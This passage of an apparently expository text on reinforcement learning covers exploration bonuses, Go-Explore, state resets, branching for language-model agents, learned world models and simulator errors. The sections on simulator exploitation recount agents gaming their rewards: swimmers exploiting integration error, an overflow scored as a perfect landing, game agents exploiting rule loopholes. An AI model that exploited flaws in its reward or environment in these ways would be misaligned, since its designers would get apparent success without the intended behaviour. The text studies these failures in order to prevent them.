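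An example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner tries it 100 times. For a reward fixed in advance, the average over these trials is usually within about 0.05 of the true average. But about 37 of the states will not have come up. If someone then sets the reward to 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, the learner predicts that the action earns nothing, although it earns about 0.37 on average. To predict accurately for any reward chosen later, the learner has to estimate the whole distribution, not just one average.

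Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on how often the reward will change. Going by the factor S alone, exploring a 20-state environment this way takes about as many trials as learning 20 rewards separately, and later rewards need no further trials. The designer can learn the dynamics first and specify the goal later, using the estimated probabilities as a transition table to check each new reward in advance. The guarantee applies to rewards over a fixed number of steps, so the impossibility results for goals such as "eventually reach b" still hold.

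In environments with too many states to list, the learner can also explore without setting a goal for each one. The method in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses a measure of the learner's uncertainty as the only reward during exploration, so the learner goes where its estimates are least certain.

### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so a table of visit counts would treat every moment as new. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables, estimates novelty instead and adds it to the reward:

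$$r_{\text{train}} = r + \beta \times \text{novelty}$$

The weight β sets how much novelty counts. Unlike the bonuses in UCBVI, these novelty estimates are not generally guaranteed to shrink at the right rate. While they remain large, the agent is solving a different problem from the one the designer wrote.

The standard example is a television that shows random noise. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to find the exit of a maze, which earns 1, and its novelty bonus is the error of a network that predicts the next image. The network can't predict random noise, so its error in front of the television stays at, say, 0.5. If the bonus is weighted by β = 0.1, watching for the whole episode earns 5. Further training only makes the agent better at finding the television, because watching it is the best policy for the training reward.

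Mehta and colleagues list several ways of measuring novelty, and they respond to the television differently:

| What earns the bonus | Effect of the noisy television |
|---|---|
| Failing to predict the next image | The bonus never falls |
| An image unlike earlier ones, by an estimated visit count | The bonus falls only if the estimate treats different noise images as similar |
| Failing to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on the current image | The bonus falls for repeated images, but endless new ones can keep it up |
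| Disagreement among several networks that predict the next image | The bonus falls once all the networks predict the same average image |

Another remedy is to predict only the features of the image that the agent's actions affect. This removes the noise from a television across the room. It fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then change the channel.

Designers can also lower β during training, or train one policy to explore and a second one on the task reward alone.

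Another approach is to be optimistic only about outcomes that could bring reward. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) does this for robots when both the dynamics and the reward are unknown. Its model predicts the next state and the reward together, including how their uncertainties are related. When the learner simulates the results of an action, it favours outcomes that are both plausible and well rewarded. Once such a model has learned that the television earns nothing, the learner no longer seeks out its unpredictable pictures.

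In simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as the alternatives on standard benchmarks, and much faster where rewards were rare or each movement was penalized. Such a penalty discourages an agent that isn't optimistic from moving, because the agent hasn't yet discovered any benefit that outweighs the penalty.

### Exploration in language models

When a language model writes an answer, the dynamics are fully known. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The next state is the old text with that token added. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

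Exploration is still necessary because the texts that earn the reward aren't known in advance. Checking every possible answer is possible in principle but impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens. The lock is trivial once its dynamics are known, because they determine which sequence wins, but here the model has to find the winning sequences by writing them.

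The model starts far ahead of a random player because its earlier training makes sensible text likely. But reinforcement learning can reduce the initial variety of its outputs. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest average reward can concentrate much of the probability on single answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) calls this kind of premature narrowing *entropy collapse*.

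GRPO, a common training method, contributes to the problem. It samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the group's average. If a correct approach comes up once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains it 1.6% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the relative scores are zero and the model learns nothing. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rare correct approaches therefore receive fewer updates than common ones, so the model may drop a good method before it has learned to use it well.

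A simple countermeasure is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. Its effect on reasoning models depends strongly on its weight, and Yang and colleagues report that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without one. One difficulty is that most tokens in a solution leave the model little choice. Its uncertainty is concentrated in the few places where it plans its next move, so a bonus spread evenly over all tokens mostly adds noise to the other tokens.

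Variety helps at the start of an answer. In an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a model branched into several continuations either early or late in its answer, and the most common final answer counted as its response. Early branching was more accurate on a standard test of general knowledge. The paper suggests sampling more randomly at the beginning of an answer and less randomly towards the end.

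Researchers have also adapted the novelty bonuses of deep reinforcement learning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods based on confidence bounds, randomly initialised networks and measures of difference in meaning. A typical method, in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), averages the model's internal activations over each answer and gives answers whose averages stand out a bonus, weighted at 0.1 relative to the main reward.

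A bonus for improbable tokens has the same problem as the noisy television, because a model can collect it by writing incoherent text, as Yang and colleagues warn. Bonuses for whole answers partly avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether they measure new reasoning or only new wording. Some methods limit the damage by giving the bonus only to wrong answers, so a correct solution gains nothing from being unusual. Others use the model's confidence instead of novelty, discouraging certainty on hard problems and rewarding it on easy ones.

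Yang and colleagues found no study that compares these bonuses on a shared benchmark. They also observe that most exploration methods for language models vary individual tokens, so a hundred differently worded solutions may all follow the same wrong plan, in which case the model has in effect explored only one option.

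## Exploration in simulators that can restore earlier states

A restorable simulator lets a learner reach unfamiliar states in fewer steps, because it can load a saved state instead of repeating the whole route before each new attempt. A novelty bonus rewards the learner for visiting those states but doesn't shorten the way there.

In the 20-step lock, a learner that saves after every correct press needs at most 40 presses, two for each step. A learner that starts over after each mistake may need 230. For a lock with 1,000 steps, the figures are 2,000 and about 500,000. Saving helps even a learner that presses buttons at random and remembers nothing. If it loads its last save after every mistake, it opens the 20-step lock after 40 presses on average, compared with about a million episodes without saves.

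Choosing which states to save and return to is easy in the lock because a mistake ends the episode, so the learner knows at once whether a press was right. In most environments, the learner has to work out which states are worth saving.

### Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player crosses many dangerous rooms, collects keys and rarely scores points. For years it was a standard test of exploration. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) traces the failures of earlier methods to two problems. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of a promising area. For example, it may use up the novelty bonus in the near halves of two corridors and then have no incentive to cross them again to reach the far halves. In *derailment*, random exploratory actions disrupt the agent's route back to a promising area. If one action in twenty is random and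 every random action is fatal, the agent survives a 100-step route only 0.6% of the time.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. The program picks a state from an archive of states it has visited. It favours promising ones, such as those where the player holds more keys.
2. It restores that state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
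4. It adds every new state to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If it has reached a known state with a higher score or in fewer steps, it replaces the old record.

Almost every frame of a game differs slightly from the others, so the program shrinks each frame to a small grey image and groups frames that then look the same into one *cell*. If the images keep too much detail, the archive fills up with near-duplicates, but if they keep too little, new places look like old ones and exploration stops. The program therefore adjusts the resolution as it explores.

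The search produces lists of actions that work only if the game repeats itself exactly. In a second stage, called *robustification*, a learning algorithm uses these lists as demonstrations to train a policy in a version of the game with added randomness. The finished policy plays without restoring earlier states.

| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 4,753 | 6,463 |
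| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells defined by a designer | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, cells defined by a designer, no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The first version of the algorithm, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had already averaged 666,474 points on Montezuma's Revenge using designed cells.

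The designed cells recorded the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. A designer might otherwise have used the same knowledge to write shaping rewards for reaching rooms and picking up keys. Using it to define the archive's cells is less risky because the game's own score still defines the task, so a bad choice of cells can make the search fail but can't change which policy is optimal.

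Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a given shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. The arm received a reward only when the object was in place. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a novelty bonus based on Go-Explore's cells also found none, although it trained on 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search used. After robustification, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

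### Returning without a saved state

The real world cannot be restored to an earlier state, so a policy used there must work without restoring. Go-Explore restores states only during its search, but even that can make luck look like skill. Suppose a route has ten jumps, each of which succeeds one time in twenty whatever the player does. A learner that saves after each success and restores after each failure completes the route in about 200 jumps. A policy that has to make all ten jumps in a row succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts, and robustification cannot improve those odds.

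Ecoffet and colleagues therefore built a version that returns to a state by taking actions. It trains a policy to follow the cells of the best earlier route to the chosen state, and explores from there. Returning takes longer, but the learner can detect unrepeatable routes early. It can also explore by aiming for nearby cells, which eventually found more than four times as many cells as random actions did. This version scored far below the one that restores states but well above earlier algorithms (last row of the table). It still trained in an emulator, so the result doesn't show that a physical robot could make that many attempts.

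### What restoring makes learnable

Go-Explore has no guarantee of finding a good policy. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* proves such guarantees for restorable simulators with too many states to list. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, such as those a given neural network can represent, and must discard the wrong ones.

A learner can test a candidate value function by checking whether it satisfies the Bellman equation, but single samples can give the wrong answer. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The correct candidate values the action at 5, so its squared error is 25 whichever state the learner reaches. A wrong candidate that values the action and both next states at 5 has an error of 0, so the learner would keep it and reject the correct one.

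If the learner can restore the state 100 times and take the action each time, it can compare a candidate's value with the average result. The correct candidate's squared error then falls to about 0.25. The wrong candidate also passes this test, but it fails when the learner checks its values for the two next states. The simulator has to draw fresh random numbers after each restore. If the saved state includes the state of the random number generator, the learner gets the same result all 100 times.

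The paper's main algorithm, SimGolf, follows the most optimistic candidate that has passed every test so far. It then samples repeatedly from the states it visited to eliminate more candidates. For episodes of H steps and a permitted error of ε, the number of episodes needed is on the order of

$$\frac{H^5\, C^2 \log |\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here |𝒬| is the number of candidates, and C, the *coverability*, measures how different the places are that different policies visit. It is small if a single distribution over states and actions covers them all, so that no policy visits any state much more often than the distribution does. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes.

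The guarantee assumes a small C and a set of candidates that includes the correct value function. Earlier algorithms for ordinary episodes needed stronger assumptions, commonly that applying a step of value iteration to any candidate gives another function in the set. A larger network may violate this requirement even if a smaller one satisfied it. The paper conjectures that ordinary episodes are not enough under SimGolf's weaker assumptions.

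One application is a robot whose camera also shows street traffic, which changes over time but which the robot cannot influence. Earlier guarantees for such environments required either that the robot's actions have deterministic outcomes or that the image split into separate parts. SimGolf requires neither, but it does need a set of candidate rules for inferring the robot's situation from the image, and the set must include the correct rule.

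Nobody knows how to run SimGolf efficiently, because it has to search through all the remaining candidates in every round. A second algorithm in the same paper, RVFS, avoids this search under stronger assumptions. Like Go-Explore, RVFS stores states to return to, then trains a policy that acts without restoring them. But RVFS adds a state when its value estimates fail a test there, whereas Go-Explore adds a state when the image of that state looks new. RVFS's bound on the number of samples grows with the 23rd power of the episode length, so it is little help in estimating how many a real task would take.

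Later work shows how much these guarantees depend on having candidate value functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the learner only a set of policies and ask for one nearly as good as the best. They prove that in some environments the number of samples this requires grows exponentially with the episode length, even with a queryable simulator. Their example resembles a lock where a wrong press leads into a chain of useless states instead of ending the episode. Each state shows a picture from a collection so large that the learner almost never sees the same one twice. The learner can restore any state it has visited, but it can't tell whether a press was right until the last step, so it has to guess the whole sequence.

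Such environments become learnable if the learner can both restore earlier states and start from random states that cover every part of the environment, though neither ability is enough alone. The learner works backwards from the last step, trying each action from the same state to find out what kind of state it is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this for environments with a limited number of hidden states behind the observations.

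### Starting near the goal

Working backwards is also a practical way to train agents, and it can replace reward terms. Suppose the lock learner first starts one press from the end, where half of all random presses open the lock. Once it knows the last button, it starts two presses from the end, and so on. It needs about two attempts to find each button, so learning the whole lock takes about 40 episodes. The designer doesn't need to add rewards along the way, because each stage starts the learner close enough to reach the reward for opening the lock.

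Go-Explore's second stage uses a modified form of the "backward algorithm" that Salimans and Chen published in 2018. Training begins near the end of a recorded run, and the starting point moves back as the agent learns to match the recording. A restorable simulator can provide these starting points only if a person, or a search like Go-Explore's, has already recorded a run that reaches the goal. With a queryable simulator, a designer can specify a starting state directly, such as a robot arm that already holds the cup.

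Changing the starting states is safer than changing the reward in one respect. The best action in a state depends on what can happen next, not on where the episode began, so an agent that learns the best action in every state will behave the same way whatever states it started from in training.

Real agents often have to compromise between states, so the choice of starting states affects what they learn. Suppose a robot should carry full mugs slowly and empty ones quickly, but can't see whether a mug is full. If the designer starts most episodes with empty mugs to make learning easier, the robot may learn to carry every mug quickly, even though most mugs in the kitchen are full.

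Starting states that never occur in the real task can be worse. In an example from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the correct action sequence earns 1 from a quarter of the starting states and 0 from another quarter, which the agent could never reach in the real task. Reversing the last action swaps these two results. From the remaining half, every sequence earns 0.5 on average. All sequences therefore average 0.5 overall, and the learner can't tell from the rewards from these starts which one is correct.

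### Editing the rest of the environment

Designers also change what the agent observes, how its outputs control the motors and when an episode ends. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) calls all such changes, including those to the reward, *environment shaping*. It argues that this manual work is the main obstacle to applying reinforcement learning to new robot tasks, and that most practitioners spend their effort on it rather than on the learning algorithm.

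To measure the effect of shaping, researchers took robot tasks from a standard collection and removed one kind of shaping at a time before training. They scored every policy in an environment without any shaping.

| Shaping removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Detailed reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Processed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
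| Processed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Early end of failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

For the humanoid, the detailed reward mattered less than the observations, the actions or the rule for ending episodes. A program that automates only reward design would therefore leave much of the design work undone. The effects also differed between robots. Without varied starting states, the hand learned nothing useful, while the four-legged robot did slightly better.

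Some of these edits can change the task. Suppose a humanoid robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door 40 steps away, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps. It loses 40 points if it walks to the door and 1,000 if it lies on the floor for the whole episode. To avoid wasting time on hopeless attempts, the designer ends the episode whenever the robot falls. The best policy is now to fall at the first step, which loses only 1 point.

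Park and colleagues guard against this by choosing edits based on how well the trained agent does in the original environment. The falling robot would have a high training return but a very low test score, so the designer would reject the rule that produced it.

### Branching the attempts of language-model agents

When a language model only writes text, a program can restore an earlier state by feeding the beginning of the text back into the model, as *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes. Restarting from an earlier state can provide a training signal for GRPO when every answer in a group would otherwise fail. It can also show which steps of an answer matter, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every step the same credit or blame.

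In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have a language model write its reasoning as separate steps. When an answer is wrong, the model marks one step as the first mistake and writes several new continuations from just before it. Training on these continuations uses only the new text. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model learned two to three times faster with this method than with GRPO or with restarts from random steps.

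In their theory, if only a tenth of the states a model visits offer a clearly better action, restarting only from those states reduces the samples needed for a guaranteed improvement by a factor of 100. The model diagnoses its own errors less reliably than the theory assumes. Continuations were correct nearly twice as often when the retained reasoning contained no error as when it still did.

Agents that use a computer also change files and web pages, so a program has to restore those along with the text. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that a program can save. After one complete attempt, the program returns to the steps where the model was least certain, tries other actions there and compares the results.

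Comparing attempts with the same beginning removes some of the noise in the learning signal. If G is the final result and V(sₜ) the expected result from the branching point sₜ, the variance of G has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s_t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_t)\big)$$

Suppose half of all beginnings lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The total variance in success is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the beginning and 0.09 from what happens afterwards. Among attempts that share a beginning, only the 0.09 remains, so comparing them shows the effect of later actions more clearly.

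The branched method's success rates were 4.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's on a simulated shopping site, household tasks described in text, and real software problems. On the software problems, the rate rose from 24.0% to 29.8%. Saving and restoring states added at most 4.2% to the running time.

The choice of branching points mattered here too. On the shopping site, branching where the model was least certain gave 67.8% success, compared with 64.5% for random points and 60.8% for the points where it was most certain. But uncertainty is an imperfect guide. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that a model may be uncertain between two wordings with the same effect, where branching is a waste. A choice between a good and a bad action can matter much more, even if the model is less uncertain about it.

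*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applies branching to software tasks that can take hours. When an attempt fails, the model reads a record of it and the test feedback, then chooses a saved state and writes the first action of a new continuation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.1% in at least one of four fresh attempts. With branching, it solved 85.8% and used less than half as many tokens as the four attempts.

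Much of the difference arises because the fresh attempts had no feedback from the tests. When the program restored saved states without a new first action, the success rate was 49.6%, below that of four fresh attempts. A restored conversation still contains the reasoning that preceded the failure, so the model probably tends to repeat its mistake. Learning from each failure before trying again also helped. Planning eight branches together raised the rate to 76.1%, while planning up to eight one at a time raised it to 91.2%.

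Liu and colleagues also used branching to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 |
| With branching | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so the untrained model is the fairer baseline there. Compared with that model, branching gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench but only 3.5 on DeepSWE, or about four tasks. When both initial attempts at a task failed, the training also used test feedback to write new first actions. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of restoring earlier states from the benefit of the test feedback.

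### What a saved sandbox leaves out

To restore an earlier state, a program has to return the conversation and the computer to the same moment. If it rewinds only the conversation, the model may try to fix a file that it has already changed. Liu and colleagues save the state of the whole disk after each of the agent's turns by storing only what has changed. They don't branch in the middle of a turn, because no point in the conversation would match the computer's state. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also branches only between complete agent steps.

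A saved disk doesn't include running programs. Liu and colleagues therefore forbid background processes, which rules out tasks where the agent has to keep a web server running while it tests a page. Saving the computer's full memory at every step would solve this but would take a lot of storage. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a method that uses less storage. It keeps a frozen copy of the running process and can restore it in milliseconds.

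Instead of saving sandboxes, a program can repeat the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, as in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026). This takes longer and recreates the earlier state only if every command has the same effect as before. For example, a command that installs the newest version of a package may install a different version when repeated.

None of these methods can restore a computer that someone else controls. If an agent buys a train ticket on a live website, restoring its sandbox erases the sandbox's record of the purchase, but the railway still has the booking. Researchers therefore train such agents on simulated sites or run them offline, as Liu and colleagues did for DeepSWE.

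## Rewards designed on an incorrect model of the environment

Simulated websites and simulated robots model the environments where agents will eventually work. A designer can use such a model to check a reward before using it on a real machine, by finding the best policy for that reward in the model, watching what the policy does and revising the reward. In the environment with hard ground and sand, the bonus of 2 points for trying to leave the hard ground passed this check because the agent still stayed in the sand to eat.

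The result depends on the transition table, which puts the chance of getting out of the sand at 60%. If the true chance is above about 91%, the agent does better by leaving to collect the bonus again. The designer can find this threshold by varying that probability in the model, but only if they realize the 60% estimate might be wrong.

Strong optimisation makes such errors more dangerous because it favours plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose every plan is worth 0 and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. Searching more plans raises the predicted value of the best one, but its true value is still 0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the term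 *simulator exploitation* for policies that perform very well in simulation because of such errors but fail in the real world.

### Exploiting a physics engine

The older examples come mostly from evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best designs in a population with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved. Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures made of blocks in a simulator that approximated motion in small time steps, with errors that built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

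Another simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells to save computing time. Evolution reduced soft robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without being detected, and the physics engine's correction pushed them back up, so the robots vibrated across the floor. In a 1997 project on braking aircraft during carrier landings, the evolved controllers applied forces too large for the computer to store. The stored value overflowed to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

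Policies trained with reinforcement learning still find such errors. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a research robot, reports policies that earned high simulated rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, a movement the physical robot could not reproduce. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy directly controlling a simulated robotic fish commanded an oscillation too fast for the real motor. The paper suggests that a policy can earn reward by exploiting anything its simulator can't penalise, though the experiments don't prove this in general.

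### Telling a dynamics error from a reward error

A policy that does well in simulation but poorly in reality may have exploited flaws in the simulated dynamics or in the reward. To find out which, a designer can run the policy in both settings and compare the written reward it earns.

| Written reward in simulation | Written reward in reality | Task score in reality | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
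| high | low | low | dynamics |
| high | high | low | reward |

Sims's experiments include faults in both the score and the simulated dynamics. For creatures on land, the score was average speed over ten seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A real tower would fall just as fast, so the fault was in the score. Sims corrected it by letting each body settle before measuring its speed. The twitching swimmer resulted from a fault in the dynamics, since a real copy would have gone almost nowhere.

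A designer without hardware can rerun the policy with smaller time steps or in another physics engine. The vibrating robots would probably fail immediately. However, two engines may share the same simplification, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. If a policy fails because of the dynamics, the designer still has to test the reward after repairing the simulator.

The way an error is fixed doesn't show what kind of error it was. In a case from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II left the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary, but they could instead have changed the reward to penalise leaving.

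When the game is the final environment, designers also have no reality to compare it with. In a hide-and-seek game from 2020, seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelters, because the rules let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The code fully specified the transition function, but the designers misunderstood what the code allowed.

### Learned world models

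A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what happens next. A program can use it as a simulator by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The model's errors are harder to find than bugs in a physics engine because no line of code contains them.

Dharna and colleagues recount an early example by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. It found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick works in the real game. The agent also received the model's internal state as input, which made the model easier to manipulate.

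In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published model of a four-legged robot, trained policies inside it and tested them in a separate physics simulator. Policies trained in the rebuilt single-network models fell in all 80 test episodes, although at most 0.2% of their episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall.

Much of this difference comes from the recordings. They contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. The failing policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy.

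More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the published model. All of them predicted the test physics better than the original did, at both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running a policy already known to walk in each copy, and measuring how well it followed its commands, was a better guide. The copies' scores on this test had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well policies newly trained in them walked. The test requires a working policy, which someone building a first simulator may not have, and Singh's evidence comes from one simulated robot with one gait.

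Video prediction models show a similar mismatch. *DRILL* (2026) trains a world model to produce updates that improve the policy. In its experiments, such a model could give better policies even with 17% higher error in predicting the next image.

### Limiting the damage from prediction errors

One common remedy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

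Here u measures how much several networks, called an *ensemble*, disagree about the next state, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a familiar step has a predicted reward of 1 with no disagreement, while an unfamiliar leap has a predicted reward of 3 with a disagreement of 2.5. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces the leap's reward to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes the step. But networks trained on the same recordings may agree on the same wrong prediction, and then the penalty is too small.

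Singh found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well but understated their size, by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 42 after 368 steps. The penalty can also make the reward wrong. In a simulator trained on six million transitions, it outweighed any reward the robot could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode immediately, like the humanoid that falls over to stop losing points. Singh attributes some of that simulator's problems to mistakes in its training.

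Errors build up less in shorter imagined runs. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, a run of 100 steps goes wrong 63% of the time and a run of eight steps only 8%. How the model is trained also matters. In Singh's tests, a model trained to predict a single step was more accurate one step ahead than a model trained on its own eight-step predictions, but its error after two seconds was 2.6 times as large.

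Short runs from the usual start never reach the later parts of a task. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts some imagined runs at recorded moments where the outcome is decided, especially moments where the current policy failed. It also updates the world model partway through training with new recordings of the improved policy, whose behaviour now differs from that in the original data.

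Another approach is to look for the errors deliberately. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* sets up a game in which one player searches for the policy π whose value differs most between the real environment M and the simulator M̂. The other player adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big|\,V^\pi_M - V^\pi_{\hat M}\,\big|$$

A designer can also restrict the policy instead of improving the model. The robotic fish used a controller with a few adjustable swimming parameters, so the simulator had to be accurate only for the movements those parameters could produce. Its designers never ran an unrestricted policy on the real fish, so they don't know whether a better model of the water would have worked as well.

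### Where the reward comes from inside a learned model

A model that predicts video produces only images. It stores no positions from which to compute a reward, so the reward for an imagined run has to come from another prediction. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists reward design among the main differences between methods of this kind.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings included labels for events such as obtaining an item. These labels supplied rewards for 20 tasks, and part of the network learned to predict the rewards. The agent then practised in a learned simulation of the game, without interacting with the game itself during training.

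Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long test games. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get one. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that used a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the recordings. Two precautions addressed false optimism. The world model learned its dynamics from ordinary play rather than a selection of successes, which could have made success look too easy. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the human players.

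Jiang and colleagues trained *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A small image classifier judged whether each attempt imagined by the world model had succeeded. This adds a second source of error, because the world model may show a successful grasp that would fail in reality, and the classifier will reward it. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) has the world model predict the reward as well, and retrains it on successes and near misses from each new policy.

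The table shows success rates from *WoVR*. The first column covers LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the other two cover real robot arms, with 30 trials per task. On LIBERO, each reinforcement learning method was allowed 2,500 runs in the target environment for each group of tasks.

| Training | LIBERO | Franka arm | AgileX arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
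| Reinforcement learning in the target environment | 44.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Earlier world-model method (WMPO) | 50.9% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

The world model made better use of a small budget because the policy could practise in it many more times. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage. Training in a world model adapted with 500 runs gave 66.0% success, while training directly in the target environment gave 58.8%, even with true rewards and five times as many runs. The improvement also depended on the model's quality. On one group of tasks, the policy improved by 0.8 points with a world model that had no data from those tasks and by 33.4 points with the adapted one.

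### Randomised physics

A designer who knows which physical quantities are uncertain can vary them in the simulator. In *physics randomisation*, each training episode draws friction, mass, motor delay and similar quantities from chosen ranges, and the policy has to do well on average. Suppose a jittering gait gets a reward of 10 at friction levels that occur in one episode in ten and nothing otherwise, while ordinary walking always gets 6. Jittering then averages 1, so the agent learns to walk. Randomisation would not remove an error present in every version of the simulator, such as Sims's faulty time steps.

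*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) showed that choosing what to vary in a simulator can matter more than general realism. The robot had to swing a tool held between two fingers to a given angle. Policies trained in a detailed commercial-grade simulator, which treated the motors as nearly instant and exact, failed completely on the real robot, swaying the tool in random directions or dropping it. A policy trained in a much simpler simulator, with up to 10% random variation in friction and delays in the motors' response, succeeded about 93% of the time. It succeeded about 83% of the time with a second tool whose friction the researchers had not measured.

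Suitable ranges also depend on the reward. A reward for speed may produce a gait that works only on firm ground, and ranges that are too wide may make the task impossible. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to choose both the reward and the ranges. A language model writes a reward that includes terms for safe movement, and a policy trains on it with ordinary physics. The program then changes one physical quantity at a time to find the range in which this policy still works. The language model uses those results to choose the randomisation ranges, and a final policy trains on the same reward with the physics varied within those ranges. The results were competitive with human designs on walking and turning a cube in a robot hand. The method also taught a robot dog to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

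### Inverse reward design

Randomisation doesn't help with something the designer never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on the maps she has in mind, but it has no penalty for lava, so when the robot encounters lava, it drives straight through.

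Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose this reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment she was imagining. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, M̃ the environment she had in mind and w a candidate for the weights she really wants. The probability of each candidate is then

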